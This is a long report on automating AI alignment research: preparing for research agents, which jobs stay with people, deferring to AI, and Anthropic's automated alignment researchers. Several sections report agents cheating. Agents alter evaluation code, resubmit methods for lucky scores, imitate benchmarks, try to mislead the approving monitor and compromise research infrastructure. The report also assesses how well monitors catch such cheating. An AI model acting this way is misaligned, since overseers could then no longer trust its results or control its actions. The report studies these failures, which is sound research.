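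Two such years would contain 3 + 10 = 13 years of work at the old pace. The team would have done two years of that work without AI, so AI adds 11, and half of 11 is 5.5. Halving all 13 instead gives 6.5 years, which is only 4.5 more than the team would have done without AI. Greenblatt's six is a fair rounding if "the benefit" means the 11 extra years.

To estimate what preparation might be worth in this scenario, suppose that delay causes the whole loss, that each new AI takes *d* years to put to use, and that the team works at its previous speed in the meantime. The first year then yields 3 − 2*d* years of work and the second 10 − 7*d*, for a total of 13 − 9*d*. To lose half of the 11 extra years, *d* would have to be about 0.61, or a little over seven months. Each month cut from both delays would gain the team nine months of work at its original pace, two in the first year and seven in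 the second. Greenblatt also had other causes in mind, so his delay would be shorter than seven months, and the serial steps in Kwa's 42-day project suggest that a real team would gain less from each month saved. The gain is still large enough to justify substantial preparation.

Nobody has measured how long the delay would be. In the discussion of Hobbhahn's post, a researcher guessed that setting up the infrastructure could take over two years, though he had an interest in saying so because he was raising money for an organization to automate safety research. If the guess was right, a team that waited for Greenblatt's threefold AIs before starting would spend his entire two years on setup.

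*Automating AI Safety* gives examples of preparation that takes between a week and three months. In the project behind the paper, coding agents made small mistakes with popular software such as PyTorch but misunderstood the basic structure of specialist interpretability packages, probably because they had seen less code that used those packages. Teams can help by providing documentation that agents can search and guides based on the mistakes agents actually make. To write a guide, an agent attempts a list of tasks with a package, records what went wrong and tries other methods. A fresh agent then tests the guide by attempting a task with only the guide to help it.

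The post also recommends building sandboxes, in which the training and testing code is already in place and an agent changes only the part under study. Agents in the project sometimes altered the evaluation code without being told to, perhaps just to fix an error, which could make scores falsely high or low. A sandbox can prevent this by listing the files an agent may edit. The post estimates that building one might take a knowledgeable person a day, which would soon be made up if agents then tried dozens of variants.

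METR's early 2025 trial, which found that AI tools slowed expert developers working on code they knew well, gives some support to this approach. METR listed five factors that probably made the tools less useful, including complex code environments and missing background knowledge. Better guides and documentation address both of these, but they would not make experiments finish sooner. One researcher claimed that better tooling could have made a project three to five times faster while it involved small variations on toy models, with runs of under an hour. After the project moved to real models, with runs of over three hours and less clear measures of success, the researcher expected six to twelve months of progress in tooling to make it only 1.5 to 2 times faster.

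### What to postpone and what to start now

Some projects will take much less work if a team waits. *Automating AI Safety* suggests that a researcher facing an engineering-heavy project might write a detailed proposal, then do something else until agents can build it. In the post's example, a researcher could spend seven months on one big project now, or spend six months on ten small projects and then complete the big one in two more.

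In this example, waiting delays the big project from month seven to month eight. A postponed project finishes sooner only if each month of waiting cuts the remaining work by more than a month. The researcher gets ten other results, which is worth the delay if nothing else depends on the big project. If three colleagues need its software, they lose a month each. If the agents turn out to be no help, the project finishes in month 13. The post makes an exception for big projects that would substantially advance later ones, such as ControlArena, software from the UK's AI Security Institute for testing ways to control untrusted AI.

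*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* argues that how far safe models can automate research depends mostly on whether the work is empirical or conceptual. If so, a team might postpone a large set of experiments but keep working on the question they are meant to answer.

Some preparation takes calendar time no matter how good the agents are. Hobbhahn's examples are physical and hardware security, where a single improvement might take months or years, and changes in an organization's culture. He thinks a company handling very advanced AI may need habits closer to a military's than a start-up's. He also mentions winning support inside the company. If a safety method needs a large training run, the team will be asking for computing power when everyone else wants it too, so it should start making its case long before.

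### Additive and multiplicative research

Whether researchers should do alignment research now or mostly prepare for agents to do it depends on how human and AI research combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) describes two simple possibilities. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it only matters whether people and AI together do enough, with AI doing the larger share. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly act as research managers, and the bottleneck is their ability to direct the AI and judge its output, so they get more out of it the better they understand the subject.

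Suppose ten researchers have a year before crunch time, and agents will later do 200 researcher-years of work under their direction. In the additive model, a year of research now adds 10 researcher-years to the 200, an increase of 5%. In the multiplicative model, the same year also makes the researchers better at directing agents. If they become 20% better, the agents' useful output rises from 200 to 240 researcher-years, a gain four times as large as the ten researcher-years it took.

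Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that, in the multiplicative model, research experience gained today is "worth 10x tomorrow". In this example, a tenfold return would mean 100 extra researcher-years, so one year of research would have to make the team 50% better at directing agents. That seems plausible for newcomers to a subject and less so for people who have worked on it for a decade. If the team were directing 2,000 researcher-years of agent labor, a 5% improvement would be enough.

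One person replied that oversight was indeed the bottleneck, but that someone who wants agents to solve a particular problem would probably help more by working on ways to supervise powerful agents safely, such as monitoring their reasoning, than by studying the problem itself. The replier thought the bigger obstacle would be that a company couldn't use its best model without risking a catastrophe. Progress on supervision would also help with everyone's problems at once. A skeptic objected that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can tell how much such work reduces it. The replier answered that a safety team can at least judge whether it is equally worried about two plans.

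Probably neither model fits all alignment research. The additive model is a reasonable approximation for crisp tasks, where the researchers' own understanding matters less, while fuzzy tasks are closer to the multiplicative model. Another commenter found language models useful only for questions he could almost answer already, because he could spot wrong answers and verify right ones quickly. This is one person's experience with 2025 models, but it suggests that a team should build its expertise mainly in areas where it has no good metrics.

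### Pay, norms and which ideas get agents

Preparing for agents also means asking researchers to help automate their own jobs. The guides, written feedback and project descriptions that make agents useful would also let an organization manage with fewer people, and staff who fear this have a reason to keep their knowledge to themselves. A short forum post urged leaders of safety organizations to consider how to pay staff if AI automates most intellectual work within 5 to 15 years. It mentioned company shares, rewards tied to impact and agreements for particular scenarios, but had "more questions than answers". A commenter thought it fair to pay people for the training data their work provides. A team could at least promise that nobody will lose pay because an agent has taken over a task they documented, and this promise would be more credible if made before the agents arrive.

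The same post raises the question of what norms a team should have for using AI, since safety work needs the extra speed but some workplace tools may exist mainly to replace the people using them. It also raises the question of whether an organization expects to keep changing course as news arrives or to make one big bet early and ignore distractions. Either could work, but staff need to know which it is, or every new model release will restart the same argument. A team that expects to change course also needs someone whose job is to read the news and explain what it means for the team's projects.

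Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that even hopelessly incomplete research can be useful, because people can later use it to direct AI researchers instead of relying more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. He had in mind subjects such as decision theory, which might take people decades to turn into practical methods.

In the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that agents will work on a research direction only if somebody assigns them to it, usually a company's leaders or an AI they defer to. If the leaders do not respect the direction, all the earlier work on it might be wasted. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should build credibility and a widely accepted account of how their research would reduce risk. He also advised delaying engineering-heavy projects, but noted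 that such projects may be especially good at convincing people.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disagreed that company leaders would matter much. He argued that no company had a lasting advantage, and that outsiders could direct agents themselves as long as one company kept selling access to models near the frontier. Outsiders would need the skill to use AI researchers productively more than the leaders' approval. Lucas Teixeira replied that once AI could automate research, companies would keep much more computing power for their own, leaving outside efforts unable to compete. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models if these became too useful for cyberattacks, and that a 90-day lead might come to mean an enormous gap in ability.

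Whichever of them is right, Jurkovic's point holds for people inside a company, because their leaders control the computing power. A research direction might need a sponsor, a clear first project and a few results that skeptics accept before crunch time begins. This would favor ideas that are easy to explain, which may not be the best ones. Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, had the opposite worry, that short timelines might make long-term theory about ten times less useful and that a flawed theory could lead future AIs to entrench bad ideas.

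### Whether better agents will make preparation obsolete

Hobbhahn expects almost all of this preparation to become obsolete once AI systems are as capable as the best human safety researchers. He says they will have "bitter-lessoned" it, a reference to Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. He nevertheless argues that a safety team should always have a lead of at least a few months or years, so that it can immediately use each AI system to make the next one safer. Work that becomes obsolete in a year can still be worth doing if it makes that year's AI systems safer.

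This reply is convincing for simple tools that a team can use at once, but weaker for an elaborate system that takes a year to build. Prompts and guides written around one model's mistakes may be useless two models later. Private test data, secure hardware and agreements about pay should last longer because they do not depend on a particular model's weaknesses. *Automating AI Safety* argues that research automation will probably not arrive all at once, so a team can benefit from partial automation on the way.

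Successful preparation might also create risks. A reply to Hobbhahn warned that researchers who automate empirical alignment work without its theoretical foundations may set off AI systems improving their successors before anyone has a framework that would hold for superintelligence, and it singled out automated interpretability as a likely cause. *Automating AI Safety* considered a narrower risk, that its tools would speed up capabilities work. It judged this risk low because agents already handle the software that capability researchers use, and the tools mainly help with packages that few other people need. That is a reasonable answer about documentation, but it does not address the danger that a team will become too confident in its efficient pipelines and good scores.

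## Which work stays with people

After a team builds its pipelines, it still has to decide which jobs its people will do. Candidates include choosing questions, defining metrics, judging what results mean, approving risky actions, combining the evidence about the next AI system, and taking responsibility for the decision to use it. Agents may be ready for some of these jobs years before others, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to hand jobs over before agents are ready. A playbook can record why a person does each job and what evidence would justify giving it to agents.

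### Two ways to draw the line

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an early and a late stage of automation. In the early stage, agents try to improve scores on alignment metrics, build test environments and watch other models for bad behavior. People set the targets and broad research directions, and put together the overall safety assessment (OSA), a judgement, drawn from all the evidence, of how likely the next AI system is to be safe. In the late stage, agents invent their own research methods and metrics, propose directions and write more and more of the OSA, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. The human researchers then work like a funding body, evaluating results and deciding what to fund next.

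The line between delegated work and work that stays with people is blurry even in the early stage. An agent that tests a model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these small choices affect the larger judgements that people have kept, such as whether an experiment is valid. A team can therefore delegate part of those judgements without intending to.

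*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into three types. Empirical research means designing and running experiments based on a given idea of what alignment is. Conceptual research means improving that idea and working out how to achieve and measure alignment. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising its training. The paper classifies metric design as conceptual research, although in practice researchers do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. Agents could plausibly automate the rest of empirical research without automating metric design.

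This division suggests that people are needed most in conceptual research, where there is no verifiable signal of progress. Empirical alignment research takes much the same skills as capabilities research, so companies will automate it anyway, and Cotton-Barratt sees little need to hurry them. He would rather people specified better things for the agents to measure. Much of Hobbhahn's list of preparations fits this advice, because a company can automate research in general without ever building a realistic environment for testing monitors.

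The role of people in direct alignment work is less clear. In the limiting case, Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI system that already cares about being aligned, reflects on its own training updates, and accepts those that make it more aligned. People would have to judge whether that system was a safe starting point, and he thinks it would be hard to be confident about that.

### Choosing the questions

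People still choose the questions at OpenAI. In the September installment of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI defined its "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so someone else has to define the tasks. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. An agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines.

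Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how much human direction helps. They had an agent based on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks for other research agents. The agent wrote ten tasks, AI models attempted them, and the agent revised the benchmark over ten rounds. It aimed to make the benchmark hard, so lower scores were better. Because the agent could cheat by writing impossible tasks, an AI judge also checked each version for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness.

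In one run the agent chose its own subject without human direction. In other runs a person either wrote one sentence about what to measure or supplied a detailed specification and hand-picked sources. One of the resulting benchmarks, Rebuttal Bench, tests whether a model can tell if a rebuttal answers a reviewer's criticism.

| Model attempting the benchmark | No direction (agent's own subject) | One sentence | Detailed specification and sources |
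|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 90 | 84.4 | 43.5 |
| Muse Glimmer | 84 | 83.7 | 51.2 |
| Nemotron (not used during revision) | 80 | 81 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (final version only) | 98 | 83.1 | 65.9 |

A single sentence made little difference to the first three models' scores, but the detailed specification lowered them by 33 to 47 points compared with the undirected run. The effect was smaller on a second benchmark, which tests whether models avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed. There, replacing the sentence with a specification lowered Nemotron's score from 75.4 to 52, but Opus 5's only from 90.7 to 84.4.

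The first column is a weak baseline because it comes from one run on a different subject. The specification also came with sources, so the experiment cannot separate the value of a person's ideas from that of a good reading list. Still, Li and colleagues have reasonable evidence that specific direction at the start is worth much more than a general aim.

This would still hold if human starting ideas did nothing for Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which try to raise a fixed score. Agents with a reliable score can quickly test many ideas and drop the bad ones, so a person's suggestion saves them only a few attempts and might even narrow their search. The agent in Li and colleagues' experiment could measure how hard its benchmark was, but it had no score for whether the subject was worth testing. A starting idea may also be closer to the single sentence, which did little for Rebuttal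 Bench, than to the detailed specification. And people had already contributed a lot to Anthropic's experiment by choosing the problem and designing the score. A team that saw no benefit from starting ideas would have a reason to stop suggesting methods for crisp tasks, but it would still have to choose the tasks.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher would be able to set its own research questions, which would threaten this job directly. It will be harder to establish whether those questions are good. A team could have agents rank its candidate projects before the researchers do, keep both lists, and compare them once the projects are finished. Because it takes months to find out which projects were worth doing, the team would need to begin before crunch time.

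### Defining the metrics

A bad metric does more damage than a bad experiment because later work builds on it. People currently design the alignment metrics, and agents optimize against them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own metrics eventually, and a flaw that people miss in one of these would affect all the research that uses it.

Agents can already do much of the quality control. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge found a benchmark whose files gave away the answers, tasks built on bugs so well known that models had probably memorized them, and a citation to a book chapter for which the agent had saved only a university home page. It also rejected the version of Rebuttal Bench with the lowest score so far because its tasks failed the feasibility check. The agent went back to an earlier version and produced a harder benchmark that passed every check. But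 Muse Spark 1.1 was the author, grader and judge, as well as one of the models tested, so it could have missed the same flaw at every step.

People also helped when the agent got stuck. One benchmark asked models to repair code with hidden bugs that lower a training run's results without stopping it. After five rounds, Muse Spark still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run in two and gave one copy three instructions: make the tasks take hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by how the code behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version from the copy with instructions and 88.1 on the best version from the other. The instructions changed only how the benchmark measured repairs, so the agent needed a person's practical experience even after it had a subject. This was a single comparison, and another split might have produced a smaller gap.

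Someone must also be able to overrule a metric. Cotton-Barratt thinks people could become better at designing training that produces aligned systems than at measuring whether it has worked. In that case, optimizing the best available metric could give worse results than following the most sensible training plan. An agent told only to raise the score has no reason to point this out.

The case for giving agents this job would be stronger if their metrics could identify flaws the agents did not already know about. A team could train several models with different hidden faults, ask agents to design a test without telling them the faults, and check whether the test ranks the models correctly. Success would be encouraging, though planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

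### Judging what results mean

Agents can now do most of the engineering in a research project, but in one careful test they were poor at deciding what their results showed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was designed for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and computing power for experiments. Each paper's authors reviewed the agent's attempt at their question, and they scored the attempts 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

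The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of their technical problems. People patched a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The agents' early ideas were similar to those the researchers had first tried, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and quickly gave up on the most ambitious ones. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

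The agents also had trouble weighing criticism. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections the human experts later made, but listed the fatal ones next to minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Viet Nguyen, an author of the tabular data paper, objected that his agent had tried a few signals inside the model without success and concluded that no useful ones existed.

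These are only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the attempts. One reviewer, David Africa, had argued months earlier that human judgement would remain the bottleneck. Still, the scores were far below acceptance, and a run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software failed in similar ways. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them. Predictions about which skills will lag may also be wrong, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

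OpenAI's figures are also consistent with a continuing need for human judgement. In the six months before September, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This count covers only tasks whose outcome the company's AI classifier could determine. It also treats a brief reminder and a complete change of approach alike, so it does not measure how much human judgement contributed.

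A result also means little if the agent cheated to get it. Li and colleagues built HackBench to test whether AI monitors can locate the cheating in a record of an agent's work. It has 169 records from 13 machine-learning tasks. In 41, an agent had cheated on its own, and in the other 128 the researchers had a model insert cheating into the record and adjust the later output to match. The median record has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating.

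The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found on average 73% of the cheating commands in a record, and 70% of its flags were correct. Its average F1 score was 64.9 out of 100, compared with 32.3 for the weakest of the eight models. Every record contains cheating, so the test doesn't show how often the monitors would accuse an honest agent. The test may also be too easy, because the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for natural cases and would have left out any cheating it missed. In early trials, agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it, so adding such a prohibition is an easy precaution for any team.

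Before handing this job to agents, a team would want them to get good reviews from experts on questions whose answers they could not look up. It would also want AI reviewers that can recognize good work. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether their reviewers could do this, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A team could test its reviewers by mixing strong unpublished human papers with the agents' papers.

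### Approving risky actions

Some actions can cause harm before anyone has a result to judge, such as giving an agent internet access or letting it change the software that monitors it. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had already compromised its research infrastructure. People there then decided to temporarily shut down the container service used for training and restore it with more restrictions.

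Having a person approve every action in advance is impractical. If the person spent 30 seconds on each of the 264 commands in a typical HackBench record, approval would take more than two hours per run, and they would probably soon stop paying attention. A team can instead list the kinds of action that are hard to undo and require approval only for those. Any such list would include decisions to scale up, pause or deploy a system, which OpenAI reserves for people.

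This job could shrink in two ways. A team could restrict its agents so thoroughly that they could not do serious harm even if they tried, then let them act freely within those limits. Or it could trust an AI monitor to approve actions. The HackBench results are a reason to be careful about relying on a monitor, although it may spot an attempt to reach the internet more easily than a subtle trick in an evaluation.

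### Combining the evidence

An OSA has to combine many results that may share the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, a flaw in that theory would undermine them all.

For example, suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that the next agent is scheming, so the odds are 1 to 4. Each paper reports a reassuring result that an honest agent would always produce and a scheming agent would produce half the time. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the odds by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a 0.02% chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. The chance that a scheming agent produces all ten results is then 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1, or about 0.101.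 The odds fall only to 0.25 × 0.101, which leaves about a 2.5% chance of scheming, roughly 100 times the earlier figure. More papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 2.4%.

People are not very good at this sort of reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues classify it among the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and human reviewers share biases. Copies of one model also share weights and training data, so if agents that wrote the ten papers also combine them, they may overlook the assumption that connects the papers. For now, the best reason to keep people in this job is that they make somewhat different mistakes from the agents whose work they are combining.

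Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on sets of correlated events with known outcomes. Well-calibrated predictions on these would be some reason to give agents the job. The agents could still misjudge the correlations in alignment evidence, particularly if a new system gained an ability that invalidated a whole group of tests at once.

### Answering for the decision

When a company decides to use its next AI system, someone has to answer for the consequences. An AI agent can recommend a decision, but a board cannot dismiss the agent and a court cannot fine it. Better agents would not change this, so the law could still require a person in this role long after agents have taken over the others.

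In the late stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, human approval might have little substance, because people would be approving OSAs that they could only partly follow. A real funding body relies on expert reviewers and can learn from a bad grant before the next round. Here the expert reviewers would increasingly be agents, and a mistaken approval could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone discovered the error. One safeguard would be to require that whoever signs an OSA can explain, without an agent's help, its most important evidence and what would change its conclusion. If nobody could do this, the company would at least know that it was relying on the agents' judgement.

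### What happens to junior researchers

Junior researchers usually begin with the kind of engineering that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test did well, and take several years to develop the judgement that the agents lacked. Africa argues that senior researchers with good taste become much more valuable as ideas become easier to implement, and that the field should stop funding people mainly for their capacity to implement ideas. This may be sensible for the 18 months his forecast covers. If every organization followed his advice for longer, there would be few new senior researchers.

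At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments have noticed fewer people coming, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, which it probably is. But newcomers may also have used those sessions to learn how experienced colleagues think about a problem, and a coding agent that simply fixes the error doesn't teach them that. The evidence is anecdotal, and OpenAI did not report on junior staff separately.

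How much a team should invest in training depends on how long it expects crunch time to last. If it lasts one year, a new researcher might take up more of the senior staff's time than they save. If it lasts six years, a team that stopped training people would run short of reviewers just as agents' output was growing. In METR's game, Tom Cunningham worried that less experienced staff would struggle to contribute, and that concern applies in either case.

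Teams could use agents to speed up training in how to judge research. A junior researcher could review agents' papers, write down which flaw is fatal, and compare notes with a senior colleague who had reviewed the same papers independently. This would give newcomers far more practice in judging research than a single project of their own. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing supervision methods on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, so the same exercise could help a team find out which methods work.

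### Handing nearly all decisions to AI

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing almost all of these jobs to AIs. Under full deference, AIs would do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, handle outside threats and make the strategic decisions. People would still make the long-term choices that depend on values, such as how to govern the world, and the AIs would stay corrigible, meaning a designated group of people could correct them.

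The main argument for deferring to AIs is that it saves time. AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people, so a company that waited for human decisions could fall far behind one that did not. Redwood Research thinks full deference would probably be the best strategy available to a company that was in a great hurry and could not gain more time. Redwood would choose AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, because stronger ones are harder to supervise and more likely to scheme. The hope is that AIs that start out sufficiently aligned and wise would make their successors more so, and that small faults would shrink over the generations.

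Redwood Research gives these AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over rivals, provided they start out good enough. Meeting that condition is most of the problem. Redwood treats scheming as a separate issue and assumes that tests of the AIs' behavior are not misleading. It also describes deferring to AIs in a rush as hugely risky and would much prefer more time for safety work.

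The necessary lead depends on what the post calls a tax. This is the extra effort that AIs must spend on staying safe to defer to, relative to the effort they spend on becoming more capable. Suppose progress is proportional to effort and total effort is fixed. With a tax of 100%, half of the effort goes to safety, so a three-month stage of development takes six months. The company then needs a three-month lead to stay ahead of a rival that spends no effort on safety. The tax could be negligible or far above 100%, and the AIs might gain time by negotiating with rivals or sharing safety methods. Nobody can estimate the tax well yet, so a company could not know whether its lead was long enough.

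One argument against deferring to AI early is that a mistake would be hard to recover from. A commenter on Carlsmith's LessWrong essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that developers can always check capabilities against something objective, such as revenue, and try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement and a failure may be permanent. If so, capabilities research could be easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort goes into alignment.

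Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. People trust colleagues partly because they have good evidence that those colleagues are trying to do good work. Such evidence is harder to get for AIs, and full deference would rely on it almost completely, since people would no longer be able to check the results. The argument for deference is therefore strongest when a company knows a great deal about how training has shaped its AIs, and a rushed company is unlikely to know that much.

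Redwood Research describes partial deference, in which people trust AIs fully on some tasks and keep control of others, and expects it to matter well before full deference. The evidence from 2026 supports trusting agents with most of the engineering, with some checks for cheating, but not trusting them to decide when a research question has been answered. A team could keep a playbook that records which tasks it has handed over, what evidence it relied on and who can take them back. It should also set a date for reviewing each entry, because the evidence on judgement comes from a few runs with models that companies have already replaced.

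## How work is assigned to agents

Once a team has decided which jobs people keep, it has to turn the remaining work into assignments for agents. The best documented example is a system that Anthropic researchers used in 2026 to reduce known faults in language models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the system's instructions, rules and costs, and calls its agents automated alignment researchers, or AARs. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a simpler agent, built earlier that year, that reduced faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

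### One run of the August system

Each run deals with one alignment failure. Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents begin by searching the literature and writing a shared survey. The survey covers general safety training methods, methods for this failure, the failure's causes and how to measure it, and recent related work. Each entry is a recipe that includes the settings another agent would need to repeat the method.

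Five AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel. Each one repeats the same cycle:

1. It reads its briefing, the survey and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, searches the web again, and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes up its first choice as a "mini-paper", which explains the method, the data and the reasoning but contains no results.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or training text from the AAR or any larger model. Another monitor checks that the mini-paper matches the code.
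4. The AAR trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sends it to a separate evaluator.
5. The evaluator returns the scores, which go onto the shared forum together with the code.

The AAR then starts a fresh session, keeping only a memory file of what it has tried. If it edits approved code, it needs approval again. It cannot change a mini-paper after seeing the results, so it cannot invent a new rationale for a method that happened to work. The run ends after 48 hours or when scores stop improving. Ten runs produced 1,601 methods, or about 160 each, so five AARs working the full 48 hours would each average about an hour and a half per method.

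An AAR tries to raise its score on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates what share of the gap between the untrained model's score *b* and a perfect score the method closed, which is (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) for a new score *s*. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved gets an overall score of zero.

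### What the agents achieved

The AARs found improvements for all ten failures, which included deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and privacy violations. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method on each leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AARs never saw. Chen and colleagues then ran further tests on the leading method that did best on that benchmark. It still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and it beat the untrained model on almost every test with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge model grades the conversation.

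The methods behind these improvements probably also made the models worse at following instructions, and the system's safeguards mostly missed this. The evaluator rejects a method only if a capability score falls by more than chance could explain, which takes a drop of about 11 to 13 points with 200 to 300 questions per test. On IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, the reported method scored lower than the untrained model for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop alone could be chance, but if the ten comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. Some comparisons share a target model, so the true odds are less extreme.

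In two longer experiments, twelve AARs spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behavior at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but the system rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed scored 21.6. Chen and colleagues had added this check in advance because refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe.

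### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, compared with $150 an hour for each researcher, so a single human idea cost up to $1,200. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for a team of five agents, beating the best human idea cost about $130 plus computing power.

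Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, whereas the AARs' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. The scoring rule was also harsh on single attempts, because a human idea that greatly improved two benchmarks but missed the third scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

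Anthropic's headline figures for deception, 85% of the gap closed by agents and 20% by people, make the difference look larger than it was because the 20% is an average over proposals from six researchers. The best AAR method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap. Both also used the same main idea, which was to train the model to give the honest answers it already gives when nobody is pressuring it.

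Starting the agents from human ideas did not help either. Thirty runs that each began with one researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the AARs chose for themselves. In a separate test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave five AARs five different human ideas. The agents tried a wider range of methods at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and they settled on one family of methods, as the other teams did.

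### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the main experiments, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. During crunch time, a team would more likely have to use its current model on a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues tried a mild version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, only two points above Sonnet.

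Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. That set had about 2,400 examples, compared with roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million in two published training pipelines for open models. Anthropic claims in its summary that the solution was about 15,000 times more efficient than its own production training, but that figure is not in the research paper.

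This evidence is encouraging but supports only a narrow claim. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score that Chen and colleagues reported, so the 65% result, unlike the held-out benchmarks, is not an independent test. Production training also has to prevent many problems besides these ten, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

### Cheating

After each run, a monitor searched every transcript for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed attempts in 39 of the 1,601 transcripts (2.4%), or about four per run. In 26 cases an AAR resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten cases it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approves code. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one cheating method reached the top three on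 its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

The 2.4% is a minimum, because the monitor was looking for agents that mostly wrote down what they were doing. One described resubmission in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Because of this openness, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, but it warned that future models might not be so open. The rate must also be low partly because the design gave agents fewer ways to cheat than in Anthropic's previous experiment.

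### What the earlier experiment showed about structure

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem, weak-to-strong supervision. In this setup, a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as a student trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

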